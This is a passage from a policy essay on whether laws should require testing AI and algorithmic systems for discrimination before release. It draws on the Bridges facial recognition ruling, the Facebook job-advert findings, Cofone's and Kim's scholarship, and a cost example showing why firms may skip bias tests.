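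An executive order cannot abolish disparate impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Job applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. But an applicant who sues alone has to find a lawyer and pay for statistical evidence that a federal agency could once have gathered.

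### The British duty to find out

British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this public sector equality duty to facial recognition software, in a case that the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. The force had used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

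The police force acted unlawfully because it had not checked the software for bias, even though nobody had proved that the software was biased. The supplier had refused to reveal the training data on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had to meet their duty. This approach suits unpredictable correlations well, because a claimant does not have to identify one or show that anyone should have foreseen it.

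However, the duty does not guarantee compliance. Police started using the Cognitec face-matching algorithm the year after the ruling, but police chiefs learned of its bias only in September 2024. The duty also does not apply to private employers and lenders unless they carry out public functions. British law forbids them to discriminate but does not require them to check for discrimination in advance.

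In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators and none in charge. It found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

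Moving responsibility to providers need not weaken the Bridges ruling. Only the provider can examine the training data, but a police force or hospital knows who it will use the system on and can test the results without knowing how the software works.

### Can a law require people to prevent what they cannot foresee?

The AI Act and Colorado's repealed law both refer to reasonably foreseeable risks. A company could argue that this wording excludes the correlations that are hardest to find. For example, no lender would have predicted that a language model would refuse a holiday loan because the applicant wrote casually.

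Whether the discrimination was foreseeable depends on how one describes the risk. The company could not have foreseen the particular correlation, but anyone who builds a lending model can foresee that it might disadvantage some group through a correlation nobody has thought of. Comparing refusal rates by group can reveal such a disadvantage. A regulator should therefore ask whether the company ran suitable tests, not whether it predicted the result. A company that tested well but still missed a rare combination of features would then have a good defence.

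Ignacio Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (2019) argues for acting before discrimination occurs. Money only partly repairs the harm, so prevention leaves people better off. Opaque models also make lawsuits harder, because victims need some insight into a system to support their claims. Developers can change a model's training data even if nobody can follow how the model reaches its results, and Cofone proposes editing the data to resemble what they would look like without past inequality.

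In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim argues that even a well-designed system can reproduce bias, because the bias often comes from society and not from the code. Organisations therefore have to keep auditing what their systems do, in Kim's view. Amsterdam's pilot supports this argument. The city adjusted its training data much as Cofone recommends, and the model still treated groups differently, although chance may explain part of the difference.

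Kim also sees problems with liability in its present form. Cofone quotes Kim's view that disparate impact doctrine "isn't equipped to deal with issues like these", such as an employer justifying a model by a correlation nobody can explain. Cofone sees prevention as a supplement to lawsuits, not a replacement. The two disagree more about how much to expect from work done before release than about whether to have both.

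### What outsiders found on Facebook

Job advertisements provide the best recent argument for checks after release. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex and looked at who saw them. Napolitano reports that in France, women were 93% of the people shown an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the delivery of such adverts was discriminatory, and the French equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October.

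Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision. It argued that it uses algorithms to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman to whom Facebook never shows a mechanic's job does not know she could have applied. Past clicks also reflect a labour market in which few women are mechanics, so an algorithm that follows them will help to keep it that way.

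Outsiders found this without access to Meta's code or data, and Meta had no duty to cooperate. They could because Facebook sells adverts to anyone and reports who saw them. Outsiders can't test a bank's lending model or an employer's ranking tool this way, so they usually need the company's permission or a court order.

The case also shows that outside detection can be slow. Researchers in the United States reported a similar pattern on Facebook in 2019, six years before the European decisions. The Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, and nobody can now identify the women who missed out on a job. Meta could hardly have called the effect unforeseeable after 2019, and a duty to test would have given regulators a reason to ask for its figures.

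The EU is introducing a duty to test for discrimination before deployment, though it may not solve the problem. The AI Act lists placing targeted job adverts as a high-risk use, but Meta might argue that its system isn't covered because Meta built it to deliver adverts of every kind. The draft bias standard would require Meta to test the system's output, but would only recommend measuring its effects on people in practice, such as who applies.

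### The incentive not to look

A company that depends on lawsuits to tell it whether it has a problem may find that ignorance is cheaper. Suppose a proper test costs $100,000, one model in ten discriminates unlawfully, and a company that loses pays $2.3 million, about the size of the SafeRent settlement. If victims of a discriminatory model have a 5% chance of discovering it and winning, the expected cost of not testing is:

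0.10 × 0.05 × $2,300,000 = $11,500

A company that cared only about money would skip the test. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the expected cost would be $115,000 and the test would be worth paying for. Defenders of liability can therefore reply that the law should make discovery easier, for instance by giving researchers the access they need to test systems, instead of imposing paperwork on everyone.

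But even with better detection, a company's own test can become evidence against it, as noted earlier with proxies. New York's audit law increases that risk by requiring employers to publish the result. California reduces the problem by letting a court also consider the absence of testing, so a company that doesn't test is at risk too. The Bridges ruling goes further and treats failure to check as a breach. The AI Act will do the same for providers, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, even if no victim has been identified.

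### Who pays for prevention

Rules that apply before release cost money even when a system is harmless. In the example above, ten companies together spend $1 million to find one discriminatory model. That is worthwhile if the model would have turned away thousands of qualified people, but not if it ranks 30 applicants a year for a small firm. To reduce the expense, the EU's regulation of July 2026 lets smaller companies use simplified documentation. It would be better to base the requirements on how many people a system affects and how badly, because a company with 20 employees can sell a model that screens millions.

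Cofone acknowledges that prevention can also reduce accuracy, but he notes that a model trained to find people who resemble current employees may become worse at that after a correction without becoming worse at finding good employees. If some real loss remains, he points out that discrimination law has long expected employers to accept one. Several US courts have ruled against no-beard policies because they disadvantage Black men, even though changing the policy may have cost the employer a little. The principle has limits, however, and other courts have upheld such policies.

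The burden of a model's errors now falls mostly on the people it wrongly rejects or investigates, who have no means of improving it. Cofone would shift that burden to the organisations that build and use the models, because they can improve them. He would also require a developer whose system produces a discriminatory result to prove that its data were adequate.
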